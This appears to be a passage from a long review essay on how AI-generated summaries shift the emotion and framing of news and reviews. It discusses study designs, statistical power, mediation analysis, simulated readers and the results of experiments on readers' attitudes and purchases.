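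One of the audit's odder results may be an example. Right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets got more neutral summaries 62% of the time, compared with 42% for those in centrist outlets. Perhaps the outlet's name influenced the browsers, as Xia and colleagues suggest for a similar pattern among neutral articles. But a "right-leaning" label is also more likely to be a mistake on an article from a left-leaning outlet than on one from elsewhere, and the judge often won't repeat that mistake when it labels the summary.

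Comparing all the articles with all the summaries avoids regression to the mean, because it doesn't select texts by their score. Anger fell from 59.5% of articles to between 20% and 41% of summaries, and fear fell from 77.6% to between 65% and 72%.

**Length.** Length can. A long article has more room than a short summary for at least one angry sentence. Suppose 3% of all sentences are angry, and the judge calls a text angry if it contains at least one of them. The chance that a text of n sentences counts as angry is then

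1 − 0.97ⁿ

This is 70% for a 40-sentence article and 22% for an eight-sentence summary. A summariser that copied eight sentences at random would therefore seem to remove most of the anger in the news, even though it was no more likely to pick calm sentences than angry ones.

The audit provides weak evidence of this. After adjusting for browser, outlet and topic, the researchers found that an article one standard deviation longer than average had about 1.6 times the odds of losing anger and 1.4 times the odds of losing fear. They found no such link for overall negativity, perhaps because one angry quotation has less effect on the sentiment of a whole text. But these results don't prove that the fall in anger is an artefact, since a summariser also has to cut more from a longer article and may selectively omit the angry parts.

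Text length can affect other measures too. Pastorino and Moosavi found that their judges were slightly more likely to label longer texts as framed (r = 0.19).

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing short texts with short texts. *Portal vs. Generative AI in Digital News* does this for 50 Korean articles, comparing ChatGPT-4o's summary of each with a news portal's summary, which contains only sentences taken from the journalist's article. If the model's summary is calmer than an extract of similar length, the difference must come from the wording or from which parts of the article each one kept. A simple check on Xia and colleagues' data would be to score eight random sentences from each article for anger and compare the result with the full article's score.

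### When models add emotional words

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a change in the opposite direction when models edited essays. They used 86 essays arguing for or against self-driving cars, which students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the same comments, and counted emotional words using the NRC list.

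The models' general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words than the first drafts, 17% to 53% more words associated with trust, and 24% to 38% more negative words. The students' own revisions mostly changed each category by less than 5%. The models' increases are large, but smaller than the "roughly doubling" of positive and negative language described in the paper's introduction. The changes were even larger when the models had no expert comments to follow.

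Having a person and a model revise the same draft is a good design because regression to the mean should affect both revisions. The students' revisions also show how much the counts shift in ordinary editing. The browser audit lacks this comparison because nobody wrote human summaries of its articles.

The edited essays may not have been more emotional to read, however. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives, and the essays sounded more formal and analytical. Words such as "I", "it" and "they" are not counted as emotional on a list like this, while many adjectives and abstract nouns are. If an editor turns "it could help people who can't drive" into "the technology offers significant benefits to disabled people", the share of emotional words may rise even though the sentence is no warmer. A model judge rating expressed emotion might have scored some of the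 edited essays as flatter than the originals.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied a different task. A student's essay about self-driving cars probably contains much less anger than an American political article, so a model that gives everything a similar moderate tone would make the essay more emotional and the article less so. An essay is also meant to persuade, so an editor may add feeling on purpose, while a summary is supposed to be brief. The results are therefore compatible, but they rule out the claim that language models always make text calmer.

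### Calmer than the source, more framed than a journalist

The browser audit can also be reconciled with *Frame In, Frame Out*, where Pastorino and Moosavi found that larger models often framed the news more than people did. They compared models' summaries with summaries by BBC journalists, while Xia and colleagues compared browsers' summaries with the original articles. Suppose an article scores 60 out of 100 for drama, a journalist's one-sentence summary scores 20, and a model's summary scores 35. The model has flattened the article by 25 points, but its summary is still 15 points more dramatic than the journalist's.

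Framing also differs from emotion, since a calm summary can still blame someone. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the standard of comparison, researchers would need to use the same tool to score an article, a journalist's summary of it and a current model's summary of it.

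## How to design an experiment that isolates framing

To test whether a summary's framing affects its readers, researchers give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. The main difficulty is making the versions differ in framing and as little else as possible.

### Writing two versions of the same facts

The plain and escalated water summaries would make a poor experiment. The escalated one omits that no one has reported an illness. It also has 46 words in two sentences, while the plain one has 51 words in five. On the Flesch reading ease scale, where higher scores mean easier texts, the longer sentences alone would lower the escalated summary's score by about 13 points. If its readers felt worse, the missing fact or the harder reading could be the reason.

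This version is a better match for the plain one:

> Parents are demanding bottled water. Lead has contaminated the water of 14 out of 100 homes. The highest reading hit 22 units, and the limit is 15. The town has replaced just three of its 40 old pipes. Officials insist the supply is safe, and no one has reported an illness.

The framed summary and the plain summary report the same six findings in five sentences and 51 words. They differ in the order of the findings and in a few words, such as "contaminated", "just" and "insist" in the framed version. To separate the effects of order and wording, a researcher could add two more versions, one with the framed summary's order and plain words, and one with the plain summary's order and loaded words.

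To compare a pair, the researcher lists every claim in each text and checks whether the other text supports it. Checking only the first text's claims will miss anything the second text adds. The original escalated summary, for instance, said parents demanded bottled water "after" lead contaminated the supply. This suggests that the lead prompted the demand, a connection the plain summary doesn't make.

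Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, did this on a larger scale. Liu had a language model rewrite 60 news texts, each 180 to 260 words long with a list of 6 to 10 facts, in nine ways. The rewrites changed the evaluative wording, the prominence of the people involved (for example, by making someone the subject of the sentence) or the order of information, each at three strengths. The weakest change in wording used two edits and the strongest used six. The model could not add or drop facts, change numbers or add causal claims, and it logged every edit. Liu tested language models on these texts, which would also suit an experiment on readers because an effect that grows with the strength of the framing is more convincing than a single difference.

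Liu's results suggest that asking a model to neutralise an alarming text would not produce a clean comparison. When three models tried to rewrite the framed texts with as little framing as possible, they reversed only 4% to 7% of the logged edits.

People should also check the pairs for factual differences. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model replace emotive words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. They then asked 87 conservative raters to compare each new version with the original, and in 24% of these judgments the raters said that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed. Some of these judgments were reasonable. For example, one headline had described an executive order as an "attack on the Civil Rights Act", and the model changed "attack" to "criticism", which altered the claim because an executive order does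 more than criticise. Other raters may have imagined a change. Including a few pairs of identical texts would show how often that happens.

Readers may still infer different things from well-matched versions, as Sher and McKenzie warned. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) note in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling a country "a democracy" changes people's beliefs about where it is. Similarly, someone who reads that the town has replaced "just three" pipes may infer that it can afford more. Researchers can't prevent such inferences, but they can measure them at the end, for example by asking readers to guess how many people will fall ill. If readers of the alarming version guess higher, part of its effect probably comes from what they now believe about the water.

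### Choosing a baseline

The effect of a summary is always a difference from something else, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | Do people end up with different views if they read the summary instead of the article? | Length, effort and omitted facts |
| Human summary | Does the model affect readers differently from a person doing the same job? | Which facts each writer kept |
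| Encyclopedia entry | What changes if people ask a chatbot instead of looking the subject up? | Facts, sources and the encyclopedia's own framing |
| No summary | What does adding a summary do? | Amount of text and repetition |
| Plain summary with the same facts | Does framing alone, in the strict sense, affect readers? | Very little, but the texts may not resemble real AI summaries |

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia's. The comparison is a sensible test of what happens when people switch from one to the other, but it can't establish which is slanted, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise.

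*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) included a group that saw no summary. Everyone saw the same mock search results, and GPT-4o wrote the summaries from those results alone, so they contained no new information. Reading times were similar with and without a summary. However, the researchers had told GPT-4o to stress only the benefits or only the harms, so each summary repeated one side's claims. This is still emphasis framing, but the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of wording.

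To study real AI summaries while controlling the facts, a researcher could use three groups. One reads a human summary, one reads the model's default summary, and one reads the default summary after an editor has added and removed facts to match the human summary. The difference in readers' responses to the two AI versions is the effect of the model's choice of facts, and the difference between responses to the edited version and the human summary is the effect of presentation.

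### Assigning readers and asking questions

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in politics, mood and everything else, so a difference in their answers should come from the texts or from chance. But if researchers change two things at once, they can't tell which one caused the difference. If only the AI summary carries an AI label, readers may be reacting to the label. Researchers can hide the label from everyone, or show it to a random half of the readers of each version, which also lets them test whether people respond differently to the same framing when they know a model wrote it.

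Emotions fade quickly, so it is best to ask about them before attitudes. But asking people how angry they are may cause them to rely on their anger when they answer the attitude questions. To check for this, researchers can skip the emotion questions for some randomly chosen people in each group and compare their attitudes with those of the rest of the group.

Researchers should ask people how angry or afraid they feel now, instead of whether the text changed how they feel. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that when people were asked how their attitudes had changed, they often seemed to report the attitudes themselves. Someone who has always distrusted the town's officials might say that the summary greatly reduced their trust, even if it had no effect. The same probably applies to emotions. If readers are randomly assigned to versions, researchers can compare how the groups feel afterward.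 Self-reports can still be wrong because some people misjudge their feelings or prefer not to admit them. Sensors that measure sweating or heart rate avoid this problem, but they mainly detect arousal and don't reliably distinguish anger from fear.

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and found that telling some of them the purpose did not change the results. This finding is reassuring for experiments in which each person reads one version, but showing someone both versions is riskier because the contrast draws attention to the wording. Raters who saw Feroz and Kunst's headlines side by side judged the softened ones slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100), whereas readers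 in the main experiment, who saw only one version of each, noticed no significant difference.

A follow-up a week or more later can show whether a change in attitude outlasts the emotion. It needs a large sample, because some people won't return and the effect will probably have shrunk. Researchers should also check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other. If the most frightened readers don't come back, the effect of the alarming version will seem to have faded more than it did.

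### How many readers

An experiment needs enough readers to distinguish a real effect from chance. With n readers in each group, the standard error of Cohen's d, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is about √(2/n). By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result (80% power), the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero:

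d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

readers per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the default AI summaries had an effect of d = 0.14 relative to Wikipedia's, and deliberately liberal ones had an effect of 0.28. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of readers needed to detect it, so 0.28 takes about 200 readers per group and 0.14 takes about 800. Xu and colleagues planned for about 400 per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.20.

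Shu and colleagues split 1,912 readers into four groups of about 478. If the true effect of the default summaries is 0.14, they had about a 58% chance of detecting it. They detected an effect, but a replication of the same size could easily fail to.

A study with 45 readers per group reliably detects only effects of about 0.59 or more, which is larger than most framing effects in this field. If the true effect were 0.14, such a study would have about a 10% chance of a significant result, and an estimate would have to reach about 0.41, three times the true effect, to be significant. A null result from a study like this is therefore weak evidence that framing has no effect, and a significant result probably exaggerates the effect.

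Researchers can recruit fewer readers by measuring their attitudes before the experiment and adjusting for them. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, this roughly halves the number of readers needed. But people may remember their first answer and stick to it, so it helps to measure attitudes a few days ahead, among unrelated questions.

### How many texts

Suppose 100,000 people each read one of two summaries of the same article about lead in water, and those who read the alarming one are more worried. This is almost conclusive evidence that these two summaries affect people differently, but it is weak evidence about AI summaries in general, because the result might depend on the subject or on one vivid word. Adding more readers won't help, because they would all read the same two texts.

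Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculated how misleading a single topic can be, using data from an experiment on how people's policy opinions respond to learning a party's position. With one randomly chosen topic, the 95% confidence interval would contain the average effect across topics 92% of the time with 100 participants, about 72% with 1,000, and only 51% with 3,000. Coverage falls because a larger sample narrows the interval around the effect for that one topic, which may be far from the average.

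Their figures imply that effects vary between topics with a standard deviation of about 0.1, measured in units of d. If the effects of summaries vary between articles by the same amount, and k is the number of articles, the standard error of the average effect is

√(2/n + 0.1²/k)

The second part does not shrink as n grows. This table shows how many readers per group it would take to detect an average effect of 0.14 with 80% power, if each person read one summary:

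| Articles | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 1,330 |
| 20 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 890 |

With these figures, going from five articles to ten cuts the number of readers needed by two-thirds, though the exact numbers depend on the assumed variation, which nobody has measured well for AI summaries. Xu and colleagues used four health topics. Shu and colleagues used two historical events and acknowledge that further work is needed to see whether their findings apply to others.

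Researchers should therefore sample texts in much the same way as they sample people. Wells and Windschitl (1999) called this stimulus sampling, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) complains that researchers seldom account for it in their analysis, despite many warnings. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, developed a version for political topics. Applied to summaries, it would have three steps:

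1. Define a pool of articles, such as all the political news from 20 outlets in one month, and draw a random sample from it.
2. Produce every version of the summary for each article, and assign readers at random to an article and a version.
3. Analyse all the articles together with a hierarchical model, a statistical method that estimates both the average effect and how much it varies between articles.

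The variation between topics is useful because opposite effects can cancel out in the average. A summariser that makes readers more afraid of crime and less afraid of climate change could have an average effect of zero.

A model may also write a different summary each time, so researchers should decide in advance which one to use, or sample several. Picking the most dramatic one would bias the result upwards. Deliberately strong cases are useful for showing, with few participants, whether an effect is possible at all. Feroz and Kunst, for example, chose the ten headlines that conservatives trusted least out of 20. But the effect in such a sample is a poor guide to the usual effect. Clifford and Rainey calculate that if a researcher with 1,000 participants picks a topic whose effect is one standard deviation above average, the confidence interval will miss the average effect about a third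 of the time, almost always by being too high.

### Did the emotion change the attitude?

Suppose readers of the alarming summary are angrier and also more willing to spend money on new pipes. This doesn't prove that the anger made them more willing, because the researcher randomly assigned the summaries, not the anger.

*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) discusses the problem using an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay. People read a news story about either a white or a Latino immigrant, then reported their anxiety and their views on immigration. Threatening stories about Latino immigrants increased both anxiety and opposition to immigration. Because the stories were assigned at random, the researchers could be confident that the stories caused both changes. But a story might also have convinced readers that immigration is expensive, and that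 belief could have made them both more anxious and more opposed. Anxiety and opposition would then rise together even if anxiety had no influence on anyone's opinion.

Imai and colleagues explain that randomising the emotion as well, perhaps by showing some readers a calming film, is not enough, because people can differ in how they respond. Suppose the alarming summary makes half its readers angrier, and that anger makes them support new pipes. The other half find the summary overblown and become less angry, and being calmer increases their support. Everyone's support rises, entirely because of a change in anger. But the two halves cancel out, so the average change in anger and the average effect of anger on support are both zero. Researchers usually multiply these two averages to estimate the effect through anger, which here gives zero. A simulation in the lecture notes *Topics III* has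 the same structure, and a standard regression attributes the whole effect to the treatment and none to the emotion.

More generally, if a is how much the summary changes a person's anger and b is how much anger changes their support,

average of (a × b) = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures whether people with a high a also tend to have a high b. Experiments can estimate the two averages but not the covariance, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without reading the summary. Real readers are unlikely to split as neatly as those in the simulation, but people who anger easily quite plausibly also let anger affect their opinions more. If so, the usual method would underestimate the role of anger.

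Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strongly some unmeasured factor, such as a belief about costs, would have to affect both the emotion and the attitude to explain away the result. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* suggests adding and removing parts of the treatment that should affect one route more than another. For the water summaries, one version could use only "just" and "insist", which invite anger at officials, and another only "contaminated", which is more likely to cause fear. If the first reduced trust in officials and the second did not, that would be some evidence for the anger route, but not conclusive evidence, since "insist" also hints that the officials are wrong, which could reduce trust without causing anger.

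### Why simulated readers can't replace people

An experiment with 40 articles and 1,000 readers per group is expensive, so some researchers have language models answer the questionnaire instead, which costs almost nothing. They give the model a description of a person's age, politics and other characteristics, and it answers as that person. So far, simulated readers are least reliable in their small responses to wording, which are what a framing experiment measures.

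An experiment that uses simulated readers instead of people can find framing effects that people don't show. Feroz and Kunst gave their headlines to 176 conservatives and to 176 simulated ones with matching profiles. The milder words reduced the bias that simulated readers saw by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. For people, the reduction was 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the simulation with five other models, and all six showed significant effects on perceived bias, trust, completeness and openness to the article's view, none of which were significant in the human readers.

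In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. Six models then simulated each person. When the researchers gave the models a person's real starting opinion, five of the six had no significant overall bias towards either side. But the simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts, and the models' rankings of the most convincing comments were unrelated to people's. When the models had to infer the starting opinions from a person's demographics and personality, all six failed.

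Framing also affected the models' responses when it didn't affect people's. Pohl and colleagues showed half the participants a statement in favour of each topic and the other half a statement against it. People's support for universal basic income fell by similar amounts after the comments, whichever statement they had seen (0.43 and 0.36 points). Among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated people, support fell by 0.54 points with one statement and 0.05 with the other.

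Models do better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, had three models simulate 522 people who rated the accuracy of headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. All three models reproduced the direction of the label's effect. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. GPT-5.2 came close to the human figure, but the researchers could only tell because they already had the human results.

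Getting the direction right is also less useful if a model produces significant results for nearly every effect tested. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a large test by Cui and colleagues in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. A significant result from a model with both rates would be almost no evidence either way, because it would be about equally likely whether or not people showed the effect.

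Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulations are useful for exploring ideas, but that confirming a hypothesis requires human data. They recommend combining the two by using a smaller human sample to correct the simulation:

corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect in the matched sample)

For Feroz and Kunst's headlines, the correction would remove about 0.35 of the 0.44 points. This avoids the bias, but researchers would need far fewer human participants only if the model predicts individual answers well. Newer models may do so, since larger models in the same family usually made smaller errors in Pohl and colleagues' tests. Researchers would still need to check each model against the answers of people who had read the same kind of text.

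Simulated readers can also help test the questions before the experiment begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) examines the models' reasoning to see whether simulated people from different groups interpret a question as the researcher intended. For the water experiment, this might reveal that some readers take "Is the supply safe?" to be about their own tap and others about the whole town, so the researcher could rewrite the question.

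## Experiments on readers' attitudes

### GPT-4o against Wikipedia

A default summary, written without instructions to take a side, seems able to shift readers' opinions a little. The main evidence comes from Shu and colleagues, who had 1,912 Americans read about two events in US history. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour. Most Americans probably know little about either event, which should make their opinions easier to shift through framing.

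One group read summaries from Wikipedia and the other three read summaries by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a "historian and teacher". For the two steered versions, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions, based on survey data, to write from. After each text, readers gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

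| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. The average would rise by 0.10 if one reader in ten moved a full point and the rest didn't move. With about 478 readers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the default summary's d runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about as large as the liberal version's. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but it sounds like a change of category only because the two averages fall on either side of 3.5.

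The liberal summaries moved liberals 0.205 points in the liberal direction, moderates 0.177 and conservatives 0.190. Conservatives therefore didn't react against a liberal account of history, although some theories of motivated reasoning predict that they would. The conservative summaries moved conservatives 0.173 points in the conservative direction but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals. A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect on liberals.

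The default summaries had no significant effect within any of the three groups, which is odd given the difference in the whole sample. If no group moved, that difference could arise only by chance, for example if more liberals happened to get the default version than the Wikipedia version. Low power is another possible explanation. If the sample split evenly by ideology, each comparison had about 160 readers per version, and a true effect of 0.10 would have reached significance only about a fifth of the time. Shu and colleagues' Bayesian analysis gave moderate support to "no effect" in each group, which counts against the low-power explanation. But that analysis compares zero with the range of effects the researchers thought plausible, and a very small effect can be closer to zero than to a typical effect in that range. The default effect is probably real, but it needs to be replicated.

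Conservative framing had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers resisted it or because GPT-4o wrote weaker conservative texts. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative prompt could have conflicted with the model's own leanings. That would fit the audit by Kennedy and colleagues, in which the judge recognised fewer of GPT-5's right-wing summaries than of its left-wing ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to rate the strength of each text before showing it to readers.

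### Does the comparison with Wikipedia isolate framing?

A difference in readers' attitudes doesn't show that framing caused it, even if every sentence in every version is true. Two accurate accounts of the Seattle strike could include different facts. One might describe the kitchens that strikers ran to feed people, and the other the mayor's fear of revolution. Readers of the first might become more sympathetic to strikes because of what they learned. The texts could also differ in clarity. If GPT-4o explained the workers' grievances more plainly than Wikipedia did, its readers might sympathise more simply because they understood more.

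The steered liberal and conservative summaries allow a slightly cleaner comparison because the same model wrote both. Their readers differed by 0.31 points (a d of about 0.4). Prose style is less likely to explain this gap, but the choice of facts is still a likely explanation.

The liberal and conservative averages also give a rough way to judge whether GPT-4o's text or Wikipedia's was slanted. Their midpoint is 3.515. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 0.055 points to the liberal side of it, and Wikipedia's readers averaged 0.045 points to the conservative side. If the midpoint is neutral, the two texts were about equally slanted in opposite directions. But the conservative texts may have been weaker than the liberal ones, in which case the neutral point would be lower and GPT-4o's slant larger.

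Supplementary tests by Shu and colleagues do suggest that GPT-4o's own writing leans liberal. Its default accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, tended to have a liberal framing, with or without the instruction to act as a historian. The researchers didn't test those accounts on readers, so the evidence for an effect on opinions still comes from two events.

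Shu and colleagues also studied summaries of events, whereas most summarisers condense a particular article. A model summarising an article has less freedom to choose facts, and the audit by Xia and colleagues found that browser assistants mostly made political news more neutral. The 0.14 figure is therefore better evidence about readers who ask a chatbot to explain something than about readers who press a "summarise" button.

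### One-sided summaries on a search page

Xu and colleagues found larger effects with summaries that covered only one side. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned to a topic saw the same 12 results in random order, of which four gave benefits, four gave harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote these summaries under instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

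Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged. They also said how likely they were to use it and how strongly they supported a policy restricting it. The table shows differences from the group that saw no summary. Negative numbers mean a shift in the direction of the harm summary.

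| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 (d = 0.25) | −0.40 (d = −0.27) |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (d = 0.09) | −0.35 (d = −0.21) |
| Policy view | 0.06 (d = 0.04) | −0.34 (d = −0.23) |

The benefit summaries had no statistically significant effect on intentions or policy views. But their effects also did not differ significantly in strength from those of the warning summaries (p = 0.27 for intentions and 0.10 for policy), so the experiment does not show that warnings change plans more than reassurance does. It supports the weaker claim that a one-sided summary changes people's evaluation of a product more reliably than their plans.

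Readers of the benefit summaries and readers of the harm summaries differed in attitude by 0.77 points (d of about 0.52), close to the medium-sized effect in Amsalem and Zoizner's review of political framing. But each summary shifted readers' attitudes only about half that much from what they would have been without it.

Every page contained the same claims and differed only in emphasis, but people don't read everything on a search page. Participants spent no longer on pages with a 100-word summary, so those who read it probably read less of the search results, where the opposing claims were. Some may in effect have read only one side of the debate, which would make the experiment more a test of one-sided content than of wording.

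Part of the effect may also come from misinformation. The researchers took their material from credible sources, such as the US health agencies CDC and FDA, but it included popular claims that were wrong. Summaries that repeated those claims were false even though they were faithful to the search results. The researchers debriefed participants whose pages had contained false information.

**Placement** is a better test of presentation because the top and middle versions contained exactly the same words. Putting the harm summary at the top rather than in the middle lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points (d = −0.17). Putting the benefit summary at the top raised them by a further 0.15 points (d = 0.10), which was not significant on its own. Combining these differences with the overall effects gives a harm summary effect of about d = −0.35 at the top and −0.18 in the middle. Placement had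 no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

**Familiarity and trust** mainly changed the effect of the benefit summaries. Each extra point of familiarity with the topic, on a six-point scale, reduced their effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, while each extra point of general trust in AI increased it by 0.25. A three-point difference in trust would therefore change the effect by about 0.75 points, twice the average effect. Neither familiarity nor trust significantly changed the harm summaries' effect on attitudes, but these summaries shifted intentions and policy views more among people with greater trust in AI.

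This broadly fits the older finding that framing works best on unfamiliar subjects and from trusted sources. But participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, and the researchers couldn't assign either at random. Someone who found the summary convincing might have reported more trust in AI as a result.

Participants also rated the harm summaries as more useful than the benefit summaries, but didn't trust them more. A company that tuned its summaries to users' ratings of usefulness could make them more alarming without intending to.

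### Summaries and reviews on a shopping page

An experiment on Amazon's review summaries also found an effect of placement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans the seller's description of four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags). Participants then saw an AI summary either before or after four customer reviews. At each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it for a friend on five-point scales. Asking about a friend made their own budget and needs less relevant.

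The researchers made positive and negative summaries of the same product by taking Amazon's own summary and reversing its judgements by hand. For example, customers "find it worth the money" in one version and "do not find it worth the money" in the other. Both versions cover the same features in almost the same sentence structure, which controls for selection and style. But they make contradictory claims about customers' opinions, so readers may be responding to more than framing.

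Wang and colleagues report a regression with separate terms for the summary's judgement and its position. Adding up the terms gives the average shift in attitude towards the summary's view, for someone with an average earlier rating:

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |

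The negative summaries had several times the effect of the positive ones. The rating scale may explain part of this difference. A seller's description tends to be flattering, and someone who already rates a camera four out of five can move up by only one point but down by three.

Customer reviews influenced people about as much whether they came first or second, but the AI summary had much less influence when it came second. The summary and the reviews had similar effects when they agreed, but when they conflicted, the reviews moved attitudes about 0.69 points further. Ratings stayed the same 46% of the time after a conflicting summary, compared with 23% after conflicting reviews.

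This could mean that people trust other customers more than they trust an AI, or that details are more persuasive than generalities. One of the negative camera reviews came from a photographer whose shutter had jammed mid-shoot, while the summary said only that customers were disappointed. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had shifted their attitudes more. Amazon's summary helps ordinary shoppers only if they read it instead of most of the reviews, but then they miss the reviews that would counteract its influence.

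### The purchase experiment

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study of sentiment changes in summaries, reports a more striking result. According to its abstract, people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The experiment had 70 participants and used products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, according to UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the exact figures as 83.7% for the summaries and 52.3% for the original reviews, a difference of 31 percentage points. In relative terms, people were 60% more likely to say they would buy after reading a summary.

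The headline omits that Alessa and colleagues used only cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, as they explain in their reply to a peer reviewer. They chose these errors because they were extreme. The result shows that people are more willing to buy after reading a misleadingly positive summary, which is expected if shoppers pay attention to reviews, but it doesn't show how an ordinary AI summary affects sales.

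Alessa and colleagues' own count of sentiment changes shows how rare such cases are. For each of the four models in the first version of the study, only about 4% of summaries of Amazon reviews moved from neutral or negative to positive. If those were the only summaries that affected purchases, the average effect across all summaries would be about

0.04 × 31 = 1.2 percentage points

Even this is probably too high, because other summaries made products sound worse. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.9% of summaries were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative. The effects on total sales might roughly cancel out, but the summaries would still mislead individual shoppers and hurt some sellers.

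The statistical evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78. With a gap of this size, that value would require about 690 decisions, or roughly ten per participant. The test treats these decisions as independent, but someone who is keen to buy a headset may also be keen to buy a headlamp. Even if each participant's ten decisions carried only as much information as one, the value would be about 7.8, which is still significant, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

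Participants who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product. But nobody spent any money, so neither result contradicts the finding that framing has negligible effects on political behaviour.

The comparison combines two changes, since the summaries were both shorter and more positive than the reviews. A third group reading an accurate summary of the same reviews would have made it much easier to separate their effects. The same peer reviewer also asked how large a change in tone has to be before it affects decisions, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that this is unknown. Testing slightly altered, moderately altered and reversed summaries of the same reviews would begin to answer the question.

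### When a balanced summary misleads

A summary that covers both sides can still distort how readers see a debate. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions, some with an AI summary of the main arguments and some with the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages moved readers further towards the majority view than the comments did alone. The written summaries had the opposite effect. They made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less.

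Suppose 18 of 20 commenters support a ban on mobile phones in schools and two oppose it. A summary might read:

> Some commenters support the ban because phones distract pupils, while others worry about reaching their children in an emergency.

Every word of the summary is accurate, but it gives one clause to each side, so two people get as much room as 18. A reader could easily guess that the thread was evenly split. The summary would score as well balanced on a measure such as stance entropy, and a check against the fact checklist would show both arguments present. Detecting the change requires comparing the summary's proportions with those of the source.

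It is harder to say which readers ended up better informed. Those who saw only the written summary had a less accurate idea of what the commenters thought. But 18 people agreeing online is poor evidence that a ban would help pupils, so smaller changes of opinion may have been more sensible. A percentage accurately describes the thread, but it may also lead readers to treat popularity as proof. The better format depends on whether the reader wants to learn about the discussion or about the effects of a phone ban.

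*Narratives and Perspectives*, the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, reports that the experiment used six Reddit-style threads, written with GPT-4.5, in which commenters held strong views and were either civil or abusive. Readers were American and had a fixed time to read. The summaries did not significantly affect how willing people were to join in, but the tone of the thread did.

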